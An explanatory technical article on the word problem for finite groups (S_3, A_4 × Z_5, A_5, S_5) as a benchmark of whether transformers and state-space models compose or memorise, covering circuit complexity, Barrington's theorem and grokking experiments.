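# The word problem for finite groups as a test of whether neural networks compose or memorise

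## The task: multiplying out a sequence of group elements

The word problem for a finite group is the task of finding the product of a sequence of the group's elements. A group is an algebraic structure in which any two elements combine to give a third. Since the early 2020s, machine-learning researchers have used the word problem to study how neural networks handle computations made of many dependent steps. A right answer does not show how a network reached it. The network may have applied a rule step by step, recalled an answer stored in training, or used some method in between that works on the test data and fails elsewhere. The word problem makes these possibilities easier to distinguish than most tasks do, because the rule fits in a small multiplication table, but as sequences get longer there are soon too many of them to store.

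### Permutations of three objects

Three objects, A, B and C, stand in places 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to rearrange them: leave them alone, swap the contents of two places (there are three such swaps), or move every object one place left or right, with the object at the end going round to the other end. Write e for leaving them alone, (12) for swapping the contents of places 1 and 2, and (23) and (13) for the other two swaps. Doing one rearrangement and then another, or the same one twice, has the same effect as a single one of the six. The six rearrangements form the symmetric group S_3.

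A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements into one element of the same set. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc). The set must contain an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. In S_3 each swap is its own inverse, and the leftward and rightward rotations undo each other.

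A word is a sequence of group elements g_1, g_2, ..., g_n, and solving the word problem means outputting the product g_1 g_2 ... g_n. The most direct method keeps a running product. It starts with s_0 = e and, for each new element, sets s_t = s_{t−1} g_t, meaning "everything so far, then g_t". The answer is s_n. Here are two words in S_3 worked through this way.

| | Start | After input 1 | After input 2 | After input 3 |
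|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, for the word (12), (23), (12) | A B C | B A C | B C A | C B A |
| Running product | e | (12) | leftward rotation | (13) |
| Objects, for the word (12), (12), (23) | A B C | B A C | A B C | A C B |
| Running product | e | (12) | e | (23) |

Both words contain (12) twice and (23) once, but their products differ. A network that only counted how often each element appears would give both words the same answer and get at least one wrong.

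Because group multiplication is associative, the elements of a word can be regrouped even when their order matters. In the word (12), (23), (12), one can multiply the last two elements first, which gives the rightward rotation, and then put (12) in front; the result is again (13). So one can cut a long word into pieces, multiply out each piece and combine the results in order. Some papers write the newest element on the left, as is usual when composing functions, but that is only a difference of notation.

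### Abelian, solvable and non-solvable groups

A group is abelian if the order in which its elements are multiplied never affects the result. One example is Z_60, the numbers 0 to 59 under addition modulo 60, which add like minutes on a clock. The product of a word in Z_60 is the sum of its elements modulo 60, so shuffling the word doesn't change it. A group is non-abelian if at least one pair of elements gives different results in the two orders, as (12) and (23) do in S_3.

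For this subject, the important division among non-abelian groups is between solvable and non-solvable ones. S_3 is solvable. Three of its elements, e and the two rotations, form a smaller group in which order does not matter. The other three are the swaps. Two swaps in a row always give e or a rotation, and a swap combined with a rotation always gives a swap. The two classes therefore behave like even and odd numbers under addition, and the class of a product depends only on whether the word contains an even or odd number of swaps. Such classes are called cosets, and when they combine consistently, as they do here, they form a group called the quotient. S_3 is thus built from two abelian layers, the group of e and the rotations and the two-element quotient.

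Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, illustrate the layers with a car on a circular road with four stations. The input D drives the car one station in the direction it faces, and U turns it round. Order matters, since D then U leaves the car at a different station from U then D. But the car's direction at any moment depends only on whether the number of U's so far is odd or even. Once the directions are known, each D contributes +1 or −1, and the sum modulo 4 gives the final position without following the car from station to station. For the word DDDUDDUUD, the sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the car ends at the station where it began, facing the other way.

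*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), which studies how well several kinds of network keep track of a changing situation, gives the formal definition. A group is solvable when a chain of subgroups (groups inside the group) leads from the identity alone up to the whole group. Each subgroup in the chain must be normal in the next, which means that its cosets combine consistently, and each resulting quotient must be abelian.

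Merrill and colleagues compare three groups of 60 elements that have since become standard. The first is Z_60. The second is A_4 × Z_5, whose elements pair an even permutation of four objects (one that an even number of swaps can produce) with a number modulo 5, and the two parts are multiplied separately. A_4 is non-abelian, but the identity e and the three permutations that swap two pairs at once form an abelian normal subgroup, and the quotient, which has three classes, is also abelian. So A_4 × Z_5 is solvable. The third is A_5, the group of even permutations of five objects, which is the smallest non-solvable group. Its only normal subgroups are the identity alone and A_5 itself, so its chain has a single step, and the quotient at that step is A_5, which is not abelian.

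All three groups have 60 elements, so for each one a random guess is right one time in 60 and the multiplication table has 3,600 entries. Any difference in difficulty must therefore come from how the elements multiply. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three groups and adds S_5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, which is also non-solvable. Names vary between papers. Many use C_60 for Z_60, and *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses D_3, the group of rotations and reflections of a triangle, which is the same group as S_3.

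### From Dehn's question to automata

Mathematicians used the name "word problem" long before machine learning researchers did, and they meant something different by it. A group can be described by generators, which are elements whose products give the whole group, and by equations that the generators satisfy. In 1911 Max Dehn drew attention to the question of whether two given words in the generators stand for the same element. Pyotr Novikov proved in 1955 that there is an infinite group, with finitely many generators and equations, for which no algorithm can always answer this question. For a finite group, anyone who has the multiplication table can answer it by multiplying out both words. The open questions are how much computation a given network needs to multiply out a word, and whether it learns to do so through training.

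"Solvable" has two meanings here. A_5, like every finite group, has a solvable word problem in Dehn's sense, but it is not a solvable group.

In some theoretical work the question is only whether a word equals the identity, but in most experiments on networks the target is the product itself. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, point out that a correct product also settles the identity question. An identity test can also find the product, but it has to be run repeatedly. In A_5, this means appending the inverse of each of the 60 elements to the word in turn. The product is the one element whose inverse makes the longer word equal the identity.

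The task came into machine learning largely through finite automata. An automaton has a finite set of states, and each input symbol moves it from its current state to a next one. A parity counter, for example, has states 0 and 1, and the input 1 flips the state while the input 0 leaves it unchanged. Each symbol is therefore a function from states to states, and reading a word composes these functions in order. If every function is reversible, the functions and their compositions form a group, and computing the composition for a given word is the word problem for that group. If some are not reversible, such as an input that overwrites a memory cell, they may form only a monoid, which has an associative product and an identity but need not have inverses.

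Earlier work had already given networks group operations to learn. Liu and colleagues put the pieces into one framework and trained networks on 19 automata, with A_5 and S_5 among the groups. Merrill and colleagues then described the word problem as the core of state tracking, which means keeping track of a situation as each input changes it. Suppose a text reports that somebody swaps balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, and so on. Being able to say where ball 5 ends up after any list of swaps among five balls amounts to solving the word problem for S_5. Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in chess and in computer code.

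### How experiments pose the task

Usually every group element has its own token, a symbol that the network receives as a vector of numbers. The token for (12) contains no information about what (12) does, so the network has to learn the multiplication from examples. To also test ready-made language models, which have no tokens for the elements of A_5, He and colleagues named each element after an orientation of an object and listed in the prompt what every rotation does to every orientation. Fujii and Yamakita added a shell game with five identical cups. The network is given the ball's position only at the start, then receives the cups' changing coordinates, and at the end has to identify the cup with the ball.

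Experiments differ in which correct answers they give the network during training. Merrill and colleagues label every position with the running product up to that point, to make learning as easy as possible. If a network still fails, too little feedback is unlikely to be the reason. Marchetti and colleagues give only the final product, which makes learning harder because the network gets no direct information about the steps in between. Scoring also differs, and this can change how good a result looks. Liu and colleagues count correct positions, whereas Merrill and colleagues count a word as correct only if every position is. A network that tracks 100-element words in A_5 perfectly for 30 positions and then guesses the remaining 70 scores about 31% by position and almost zero by whole words.

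The inputs may be drawn from the whole group or from a few generators. He et al. draw each element uniformly from the group. Fujii and Yamakita build their S_5 words only from swaps of neighbouring objects, which is closer to how changes happen in a real scene. However, each swap turns an even permutation into an odd one or the reverse, so the length of the word determines which half of the 120 permutations contains the answer. Fujii and Yamakita therefore set the guessing rate at 1/60 instead of 1/120 when they test on longer words.

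### Why researchers chose this task

Researchers can generate as many words as they like, and each has one correct answer. With questions from ordinary text, by contrast, they often cannot tell whether the question or a close variant appeared in the training data. If the words are uniformly random, a network that misses even one element can do no better than guess, because all 60 products remain equally likely given the other elements.

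The main argument against memorisation is that there are too many long words to store an answer for each. A group of 60 elements has 60² = 3,600 words of length 2, and Merrill and colleagues include all of them in the training data, so their networks see the full multiplication table. There are 216,000 words of length 3, about 13 million of length 4, and about 1.7 × 10^14 of length 8. At one byte per answer, the list for length 8 would take up about 168 terabytes. Applying the table of 3,600 products seven times in succession gives the same answers. Liu and colleagues show their networks at most about a million of the more than 10^30 possible inputs of length 100.

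This argument depends on the number of possible inputs as well as their length. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) reports a preliminary test on S_5 with only two generators, a rotation of all five objects and one swap, and with training words as short as 8. Two generators allow at most 2^8 = 256 words of that length, which a network could easily store. The test can rule out memorisation only because it also uses words of length 512 and more. Even then, the number of possible words rules out only a complete list of stored answers and doesn't by itself show that a successful network multiplies step by step. Simpler rules that solve part of the problem need separate tests.

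Researchers can also make the task easier or harder by changing the group while keeping the form of the task the same. *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026) starts with abelian groups as a basic check, then moves to nilpotent groups (a class of solvable groups closer to abelian), other solvable groups such as S_4, and finally A_5. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) also varies group size, using cyclic groups of 6, 24 and 60 elements.

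StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), presents the task as a program-like list of assignments. Variables receive starting values, followed by between 8 and 64,000 assignments. In the hardest version, many of the assignments swap the values of two variables. An easier version replaces the swaps with modular additions that have the same effect. A still easier one assigns the resulting values directly, so only the last assignment to each variable matters. Because an assignment can permanently overwrite a value, these are, strictly speaking, word problems for monoids rather than groups.

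### The networks under test

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, passes all positions of a word through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions (attention), then transforms the result. The number of successive steps in one pass is therefore limited by the number of layers and does not grow with the length of the word.

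A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time. At every step, it applies the same learned function to the new token and its previous hidden state, a vector of numbers, to compute the next hidden state. The running product s_t can be updated in the same way, so a recurrent network can in principle keep it in its hidden state and solve words of any length.

A state-space model also carries a hidden state along the word, but updates it linearly by h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, where x_t is the current input and the matrices A_t and B_t are learned. Nonlinear processing happens only between layers. Because the updates are linear, hardware can compute the states for all positions in parallel. The best-known versions restrict A_t further. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and Mamba uses a diagonal matrix, which only rescales each entry of the state separately.

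## Why some groups need more computation than others

Keeping a running product takes one step per element. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use this method in a single pass when a word has more elements than the network has layers. Some groups allow faster methods. In an abelian group, a network can add up the whole word in one round, and in S_3 two rounds are enough for a word of any length. For A_5, nobody has found a method with a fixed number of rounds, and the standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that none exists.

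### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists study such questions with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Depth is therefore the number of steps that must happen one after another, even if everything else happens in parallel. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a method for the word problem is a family of circuits, one for each word length n. The group elements enter the circuit as bits, and six bits per element are enough for a group of 60.

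TC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth and polynomial size, using NOT gates together with AND, OR and majority gates that take any number of inputs. Constant depth means that the same depth limit applies for every n. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

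NC1 circuits also have polynomial size, but they have no majority gates and their AND and OR gates take only two inputs. Their depth can grow in proportion to log n. Two-input gates can compute majority in logarithmic depth, so NC1 contains TC0, though nobody has proved that it contains anything more.

The word problem of every finite group is in NC1, because associativity allows a circuit to multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel. Eight elements become four products, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A word of 1,024 elements takes ten. Each multiplication looks up one entry in a table whose size depends only on the group, so each round adds a fixed amount of depth. Groups differ in whether a circuit can reduce the log n rounds for a word of length n to a constant number.

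### Abelian groups: counting is enough

Majority gates can compute a sum modulo 60, and so the product of a word in Z_60, in constant depth. The circuit represents each element g, a number from 0 to 59, as 59 bits, of which g are 1. The sum of a word of n elements is then the number of 1s among its 59n bits. A majority gate can test whether at least k of these bits are 1 if it also receives a suitable number of constant 0s or 1s, and the circuit has one such gate for each k, all working in parallel. The number of 1s is exactly k if the gate for k outputs 1 and the gate for k + 1 outputs 0. For each possible remainder, an OR gate checks whether the number of 1s is one of the values that leave this remainder after division by 60.

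Every finite abelian group is a direct product of cyclic groups, so a circuit can handle any of them by running several counters in parallel. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do the same in one layer. Attention with equal weights on all earlier positions computes an average, which is the sum up to a known factor. In their construction, the feedforward part of the layer then converts the sum to a remainder using a lookup table, which grows with the length of the word because longer words have more possible sums. For Z_60 and words of 100 elements, it needs 24,000 units. Most of these would be unnecessary if the units had a periodic response, such as a sine.

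Without majority gates, TC0 shrinks to a class called AC0. Its circuits keep the same limits on depth and size but have only AND, OR and NOT gates. A theorem from the 1980s shows that these circuits cannot compute whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd or even. That is the word problem for the group with two elements, so even this group requires some form of counting.

### S_3 in two rounds

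In S_3 the order in which elements are multiplied matters, so a single sum is not enough. Let L be the leftward rotation and R the rightward one. Each element of S_3 can be written as a pair (a, b), where a is the number of leftward rotations (0, 1 or 2) and b is 1 if the swap (12) follows them and 0 if it does not. Then e = (0, 0), L = (1, 0), R = (2, 0), (12) = (0, 1), (13) = (1, 1) and (23) = (2, 1).

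To multiply two elements in this notation, one has to move the rotations of the second element to the left of the swap in the first. Doing (12) and then L turns A B C into A C B, and so does R followed by (12). A rotation that moves past a swap therefore reverses its direction, which gives the rule

(a, b)(a', b') = (a + (−1)^b a' mod 3, b + b' mod 2).

In a longer word, each rotation has to move past every swap before it. It keeps its direction if the number of those swaps is even and reverses if the number is odd. The rotation in the final product is therefore a sum of the numbers a_i, each with a plus or minus sign that depends only on how many swaps came before it.

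| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element | (23) | L | (12) | R | (13) | L |
| Written as (a, b) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Swaps before this position | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| a with its sign | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Signed sum so far, modulo 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps so far, modulo 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running product | (23) | (13) | L | e | (13) | (12) |

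Applying the six steps one at a time to three objects, A B C, gives the same answer. The order becomes A C B, C B A, B C A, A B C, C B A and finally B A C, which is the effect of (12).

The table contains two rounds of prefix sums, which are sums up to each position. The first round counts the swaps, which determines all the signs, and the second adds the signed numbers. Each position can have its own counting circuit, so all positions can be computed at the same time, and a word of a million elements takes the same two rounds as a word of six. The same method works for the car on the circular road, with the car's direction in place of the swaps.

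### Solvable groups and automata with memory

A_4 × Z_5 also takes two rounds. The four elements of A_4's abelian normal subgroup, e and the three double swaps, can be written as two bits each, and multiplying them adds the bits modulo 2. Every element of A_4 is one of these four followed by zero, one or two steps of a fixed rotation of three objects. Moving a double swap past the rotation turns it into another double swap, whereas in S_3 the corresponding move changed a sign. So the first round adds up the rotation steps modulo 3 and the Z_5 numbers modulo 5 in parallel. The circuit then replaces each double swap by the one the earlier rotations turn it into, and a second round adds up each of the two bits modulo 2. S_4 has three abelian layers and takes three rounds.

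The same idea extends to any solvable group. Liu and colleagues build transformers that work through the chain of quotients from the top, using the results already computed at each stage to determine how to relabel the elements for the next sum. Some solvable groups do not split into pairs the way S_3 does. The smallest example is the eight-element quaternion group. For these groups, Liu and colleagues embed the group in a larger one that holds a separate copy of the lower layer for every element of the quotient, and the quotient permutes the copies. The resulting network needs at most 3 log_2 |G| layers, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. For a solvable group of 60 elements, that is at most 17 layers, whatever the length of the word.

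Automata whose inputs can overwrite information need one more component, a memory unit, which holds a value until an input replaces it. A transformer layer can simulate a memory unit by attending to the most recent position that wrote a value. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton decomposes into a cascade of memory units and simple groups, much as a whole number factors into primes. A simple group has no normal subgroups besides the identity and itself. In a cascade, each component receives the original input together with the current states of the components before it.

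Liu and colleagues call an automaton solvable if all the groups in its cascade are solvable, and they prove that a transformer can simulate any such automaton with a depth that doesn't depend on the input length. Their bound on the depth grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and their bound on the width of the feedforward layers grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

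Particular automata can do much better. In one example, a walker on a line of places numbered 0 to S moves one place left or right at each step, or stays put if a wall is in the way. Liu and colleagues show that two attention layers are enough to find the walker's place, regardless of the number of places. The first layer adds up the moves as if there were no walls. The second finds the shortest final stretch of the walk in which this sum takes S + 1 different values, and locates the last highest point and the last lowest point in it. The walker was at a wall at the later of these two points. For example, if S = 3 and a walker at place 0 moves right four times and then left twice, the sums are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. The highest, 4, came after the lowest, 1, so the walker was at the right-hand wall, place 3, after the fourth move. The sum has since fallen by 2, so the walker is now at place 1.

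This method fails for A_5, which does not split into smaller layers, but another constant-depth method might still exist.

### Barrington's theorem

In 1986 David Barrington gave strong evidence that no constant-depth method can solve the word problem for S_5, the group of permutations of five objects. He proved that multiplying a sequence of these permutations is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth solution for S_5 would give constant-depth solutions for every problem in NC1.

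His proof converts any circuit with input bits x_1 to x_n and two-input gates into a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and writes one permutation if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1, so the whole list produces a word in S_5. The product of the word is e when the circuit outputs 0 and a chosen 5-cycle α, called the signal of the list, when the circuit outputs 1. A 5-cycle is a permutation that moves all five objects round a single loop.

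A circuit that only passes on an input bit needs one instruction, which writes e for 0 and α for 1.

We can build the list for a NOT gate by taking the list for its input with signal α^{-1} and multiplying both permutations in the last instruction by α. This changes a product of e to α and a product of α^{-1} to e, without making the list longer.

The choice of group matters at the AND gate. Suppose the gate combines two smaller circuits A and B, and let γ and δ be 5-cycles. The gate's list joins four lists in order: A with signal γ, B with signal δ, A with signal γ^{-1}, and B with signal δ^{-1}. If A outputs 0, the two A lists contribute e, and the product is δδ^{-1} = e. If B outputs 0, the product is γγ^{-1} = e. If both output 1, the product is γδγ^{-1}δ^{-1}, the commutator of γ and δ. In an abelian group every commutator equals e, so the product would be e whatever A and B output.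 In S_5, γ can be the permutation (1 2 3 4 5), which moves the objects in places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to places 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and δ can be (1 3 5 4 2). The table traces each object through the commutator.

| Starting place | After γ | After δ | After γ^{-1} | After δ^{-1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

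The commutator moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 back to 1. This is also a 5-cycle, so the list can serve as an input to the next gate.

The next gate may need a different 5-cycle as its signal. For any two 5-cycles ε and α, there is a permutation θ such that θ^{-1}εθ = α. Multiplying the first instruction by θ^{-1} on the left and the last by θ on the right changes the signal from ε to α and leaves e unchanged, again without adding length. OR gates can be built from AND and NOT, since "x or y" is the same as "not (not x and not y)".

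Only the AND step makes the list longer. It uses four lists, two for each input, so each level of the circuit multiplies the length by at most four, and a circuit of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions. Checking whether eight bits are all 1 takes a tree of AND gates of depth 3, which becomes a word of 64 permutations. For 1,024 bits, the depth is 10 and the word has 1,048,576 permutations, the square of 1,024. In general, a depth of c log_2 n gives a length of 4^(c log_2 n) = n^(2c), which is polynomial in n because c is fixed. If the depth grew in proportion to n, the word would be exponentially long, too long for the theorem to be useful here.

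Suppose a constant-depth circuit could multiply words in S_5. One could then solve any problem in NC1 by writing out the word for the problem's own circuit and feeding it to this circuit. Each permutation in the word depends on a single input bit, so writing it out adds almost no depth. All of NC1 would then be in TC0. A problem in NC1 is called NC1-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it in this way.

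The theorem implies that a device whose only memory is the arrangement of five objects can determine whether most of n bits are 1, if it can reread the bits polynomially many times. This is surprising because the device does not have enough memory to count the 1s when n is large.

### Non-abelian is not enough

The construction breaks down in S_3. The swaps (12) and (23) have the commutator R, so a single AND gate works, with R as its signal. But an AND gate whose inputs are themselves AND gates would need a commutator that equals a swap, or two rotations whose commutator is not e, and S_3 has neither. Each commutator moves one layer down the chain of abelian layers, and in a solvable group the chain reaches e after a fixed number of steps.

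Every non-solvable group contains a nontrivial subgroup generated by its own commutators, so the signal can persist through any number of levels. In A_5 every element is itself a commutator, so the construction works with the same factor of four. Other non-solvable groups may need several commutators for one signal, which raises the factor to a larger constant, but the length stays polynomial.

The word problem is therefore NC1-complete for every finite non-solvable group, but this does not necessarily hold for every non-abelian group. S_3 and A_4 × Z_5 are non-abelian, but their word problems are in TC0, so they could be NC1-complete only if TC0 = NC1.

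| Group | Abelian | Solvable | Rounds of counting | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_60 | yes | yes | 1 | in TC0 |
| S_3 | no | yes | 2 | in TC0 |
| A_4 × Z_5 | no | yes | 2 | in TC0 |
| S_4 | no | yes | 3 | in TC0 |
| A_5 and S_5 | no | no | no fixed number known | NC1-complete |

### What this means for transformers

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with ⌈log_2 T⌉ layers can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of length T. At the start, each position holds the function that its own input performs, written as a list of where every state goes. In the first layer, each position combines its function with that of the position just before it. In the second layer it looks back two positions, in the third four, and so on. After three layers a position covers eight inputs, and after seven it covers 128. The layers hold products of increasingly long stretches of the word instead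 of computing the running product step by step, and the stretches reach back to the beginning only at the end.

The construction is also small. For A_5, treated as an automaton with 60 states, it uses vectors of 122 numbers, two attention heads per layer and a feedforward part 3,660 units wide, and these sizes do not grow with the length of the word.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than T, and they limit its width to exclude uninteresting solutions. A network of constant depth can always store the answer to every possible word, but its width then grows exponentially with T. A network with √T layers that each handle √T inputs also has exponential width, unless it uses the group's structure.

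*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with constant depth, width polynomial in the input length T and O(log T) bits of numerical precision can solve the word problem for A_5 on all inputs when T is large. The same limit applies to any automaton that contains a non-solvable group. Merrill and colleagues derive a similar limit for common state-space models.

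This result relies on Barrington's theorem and the fact that a transformer of this kind is a TC0 circuit. Most calculations inside a layer combine a fixed number of values, such as multiplying two numbers or applying a nonlinear function to one. If each value has c log_2 T bits, it can take only 2^(c log_2 T) = T^c different values. A lookup table for an operation on two such values therefore has T^(2c) entries, which is polynomial in T, and a circuit can read from it in constant depth.

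The exception is attention, which adds up contributions from as many as T positions. No table of polynomial size covers that many inputs, but threshold circuits can add polynomially many numbers in constant depth by extending the counting method used for Z_60. Tables can handle the rest of attention, because each exponential in the weights depends on one value and each normalising division on two. So every layer becomes a constant-depth circuit, and so does a network with a fixed number of layers.

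Logarithmic precision is a natural assumption because log_2 T bits are just enough to store a position or a count up to T. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits per value, so the assumption overstates the transformer's precision on very long inputs. With fixed precision, the network is in AC0 and cannot even compute parity on long inputs.

### Why random words are as hard as the worst ones

Barrington's theorem concerns circuits that must be correct on every word, but benchmarks measure average accuracy on randomly drawn words. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average, so a shallow network might fail only on a few rare words that a test set is unlikely to contain.

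For A_5 this cannot happen. The reason is a way of randomising a word while keeping its product. Take a word g_1, ..., g_n, choose random elements h_1, ..., h_{n−1}, and insert each h_i together with its inverse between g_i and g_{i+1}. The new word is

g_1 h_1, h_1^{-1} g_2 h_2, h_2^{-1} g_3 h_3, ..., h_{n−1}^{-1} g_n.

In the product of the new word, every h_i cancels with its inverse. In S_3, for instance, choosing h_1 = L and h_2 = (13) turns the word (12), (12), (23) into (23), L, R. The product is still (23), although the element in every position has changed. If the h_i are chosen uniformly at random, the new word is equally likely to be any word of the same length with the same product.

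A network could still fail on all words with one particular product, so He and colleagues also multiply the word by a random element at the front and another at the back, then remove both from the network's answer. The network therefore receives a uniformly random word, whatever the original was. If it is right on 90% of random words, it is also right on 90% of the randomised copies of any chosen word. Taking the most common answer from 25 such copies reduces the chance of error to below one in a million.

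These steps take constant depth because the copies run in parallel and the disguise and the vote need only table lookups and counting, respectively. With enough copies, the chance of error is so small that one fixed choice of random elements works for every word of that length. A shallow circuit with 90% accuracy on random words would therefore yield a shallow circuit that is correct on every word, which contradicts the conjecture.

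An accuracy barely above 1/60 is harder to rule out, because some particular wrong answer may be more common than the right one. He and colleagues handle this by recording in advance how often the circuit makes each kind of error. After randomisation this pattern of errors is the same for every word, so a decoder can find the right answer by finding the shift that matches the observed answers to the recorded pattern. The method fails only if the pattern looks nearly the same after a shift by some element other than e. Because A_5 has no normal subgroups except itself and the trivial group, such a pattern would have to be nearly flat across all 60 elements. The accuracy would then be nearly 1/60, which contradicts the starting assumption. In S_5 the argument shows only that the pattern is nearly flat across the even permutations, since a circuit can find the parity of the product by counting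 the odd permutations in the word.

At any fixed depth and size exponent, accuracy on random A_5 words exceeds 1/60 by less than n^{-k}, for every constant k, once n is large enough. Miles and Viola proved a closely related theorem in 2013, showing that if TC0 and NC1 differ, constant-depth threshold circuits can distinguish random words in A_5 from random words with a prescribed product by only a tiny margin. Their theorem covers infinitely many word lengths. To cover all sufficiently large lengths, He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

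The words must be uniformly random. As He and colleagues point out, if almost every word has at most three elements other than e, a constant-depth circuit can find those elements by counting and multiply them with a small table, which gives it an accuracy close to 1 on A_5. A benchmark using such words would test very little.

### Limits of the theory

The bounds describe what happens as words get longer. He and colleagues note that at any single length, a large enough circuit can act as a lookup table that answers every input. The bounds therefore do not determine the length at which a given network must fail.

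In theory, modest depth is enough for sequences of practical length. Seven layers can multiply 128 elements of A_5 by the doubling method, and 32 layers would be enough for about four billion. If a 32-layer transformer fails on 100 elements, the conjectured gap between TC0 and NC1 is not the explanation. The network has not learned the doubling method or anything equivalent. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them. This also applies to solvable groups such as S_4, which has a constant-depth solution that a trained network may not find.

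The negative result for A_5 also rests on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different, which He and colleagues listed as open in September 2026. One reason to pursue a proof is that, as Eric Allender and Michal Koucký observed, a small lower bound for the word problem would imply a much larger one. If constant-depth circuits of some polynomial size could multiply words in A_5, one could cut a word of length n into many short blocks, multiply each block, and repeat with the results. A fixed number of repetitions keeps the depth constant, and because the blocks are short, the total size is only slightly more than linear in n. To separate the classes, it would therefore be enough to prove that, for one fixed ε > 0, circuits for this problem need at least n^(1+ε) gates at every constant depth. Nobody had proved such a bound either.

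Widespread belief in a conjecture is weaker evidence that it is true than it used to be. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described new proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Most experts had expected this result. But he also mentioned that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logical puzzles take to solve, on which many other results depended. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1.

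For transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, the relevant class is AC0, the problems solvable by constant-depth circuits of polynomial size. These circuits provably cannot compute parity, the word problem for the two-element group, and the proof relies on no conjecture. Even on random words in this group, their accuracy approaches one half, the rate of guessing, as the words get longer.

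## Learning the multiplication table: lookup or rule

The limits above concern long words. A word of two elements is a single cell of the group's multiplication table, and even a small network can store every cell, since the table for S_5 has only 14,400. To find out whether a network has learned a rule instead, researchers train it on a random part of the table and test it on the rest. Each element is an arbitrary token, so a network that had only memorised the training cells would have to guess the others, and would get about one in 120 right.

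### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on parts of the tables for twelve operations, nine using arithmetic modulo 97 and three using products in S_5. In their best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training cells correctly within 1,000 steps. On the hidden cells, it did little better than guessing for about the first 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to do as well as on the training cells. They named this late improvement "grokking".

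On the S_5 product table, the network fitted its training cells in 1,000 to 10,000 steps. When it trained on around 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table from training made the median time to 99% accuracy on the hidden cells 40% to 50% longer, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, more than halved the number of training cells the network needed compared with most other settings.

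The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training cells but failed on the rest, even when trained on 95% of the table. Perfect accuracy on the training cells is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a rule.

### Matrices that multiply like the group

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the rule comes from representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to every group element so that the matrix of a product of two elements is the product of their matrices. S_3, for instance, has a representation by the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle. It also has the sign representation, which assigns 1 to e and the rotations and −1 to the swaps. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations.

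In the proposed method, the network looks up the matrices of the inputs a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of abc^{-1}. If c is the right answer, abc^{-1} is the identity element e. Its matrix is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in the representation has a larger trace.

The evidence came mainly from a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on 40% of the S_5 table. Two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, accounted for 85% of the variance in its output scores, and deleting the other 15% did not hurt performance. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the part of the hidden layer that matched the matrix of ab in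 the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for uniform guessing.

They found the same kind of structure in networks trained on six other groups, including A_5 and S_6, and in small transformers. The representations a network used varied with its random start. They did not fully work out how the hidden units multiply two matrices, since each unit only adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero.

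### Cosets

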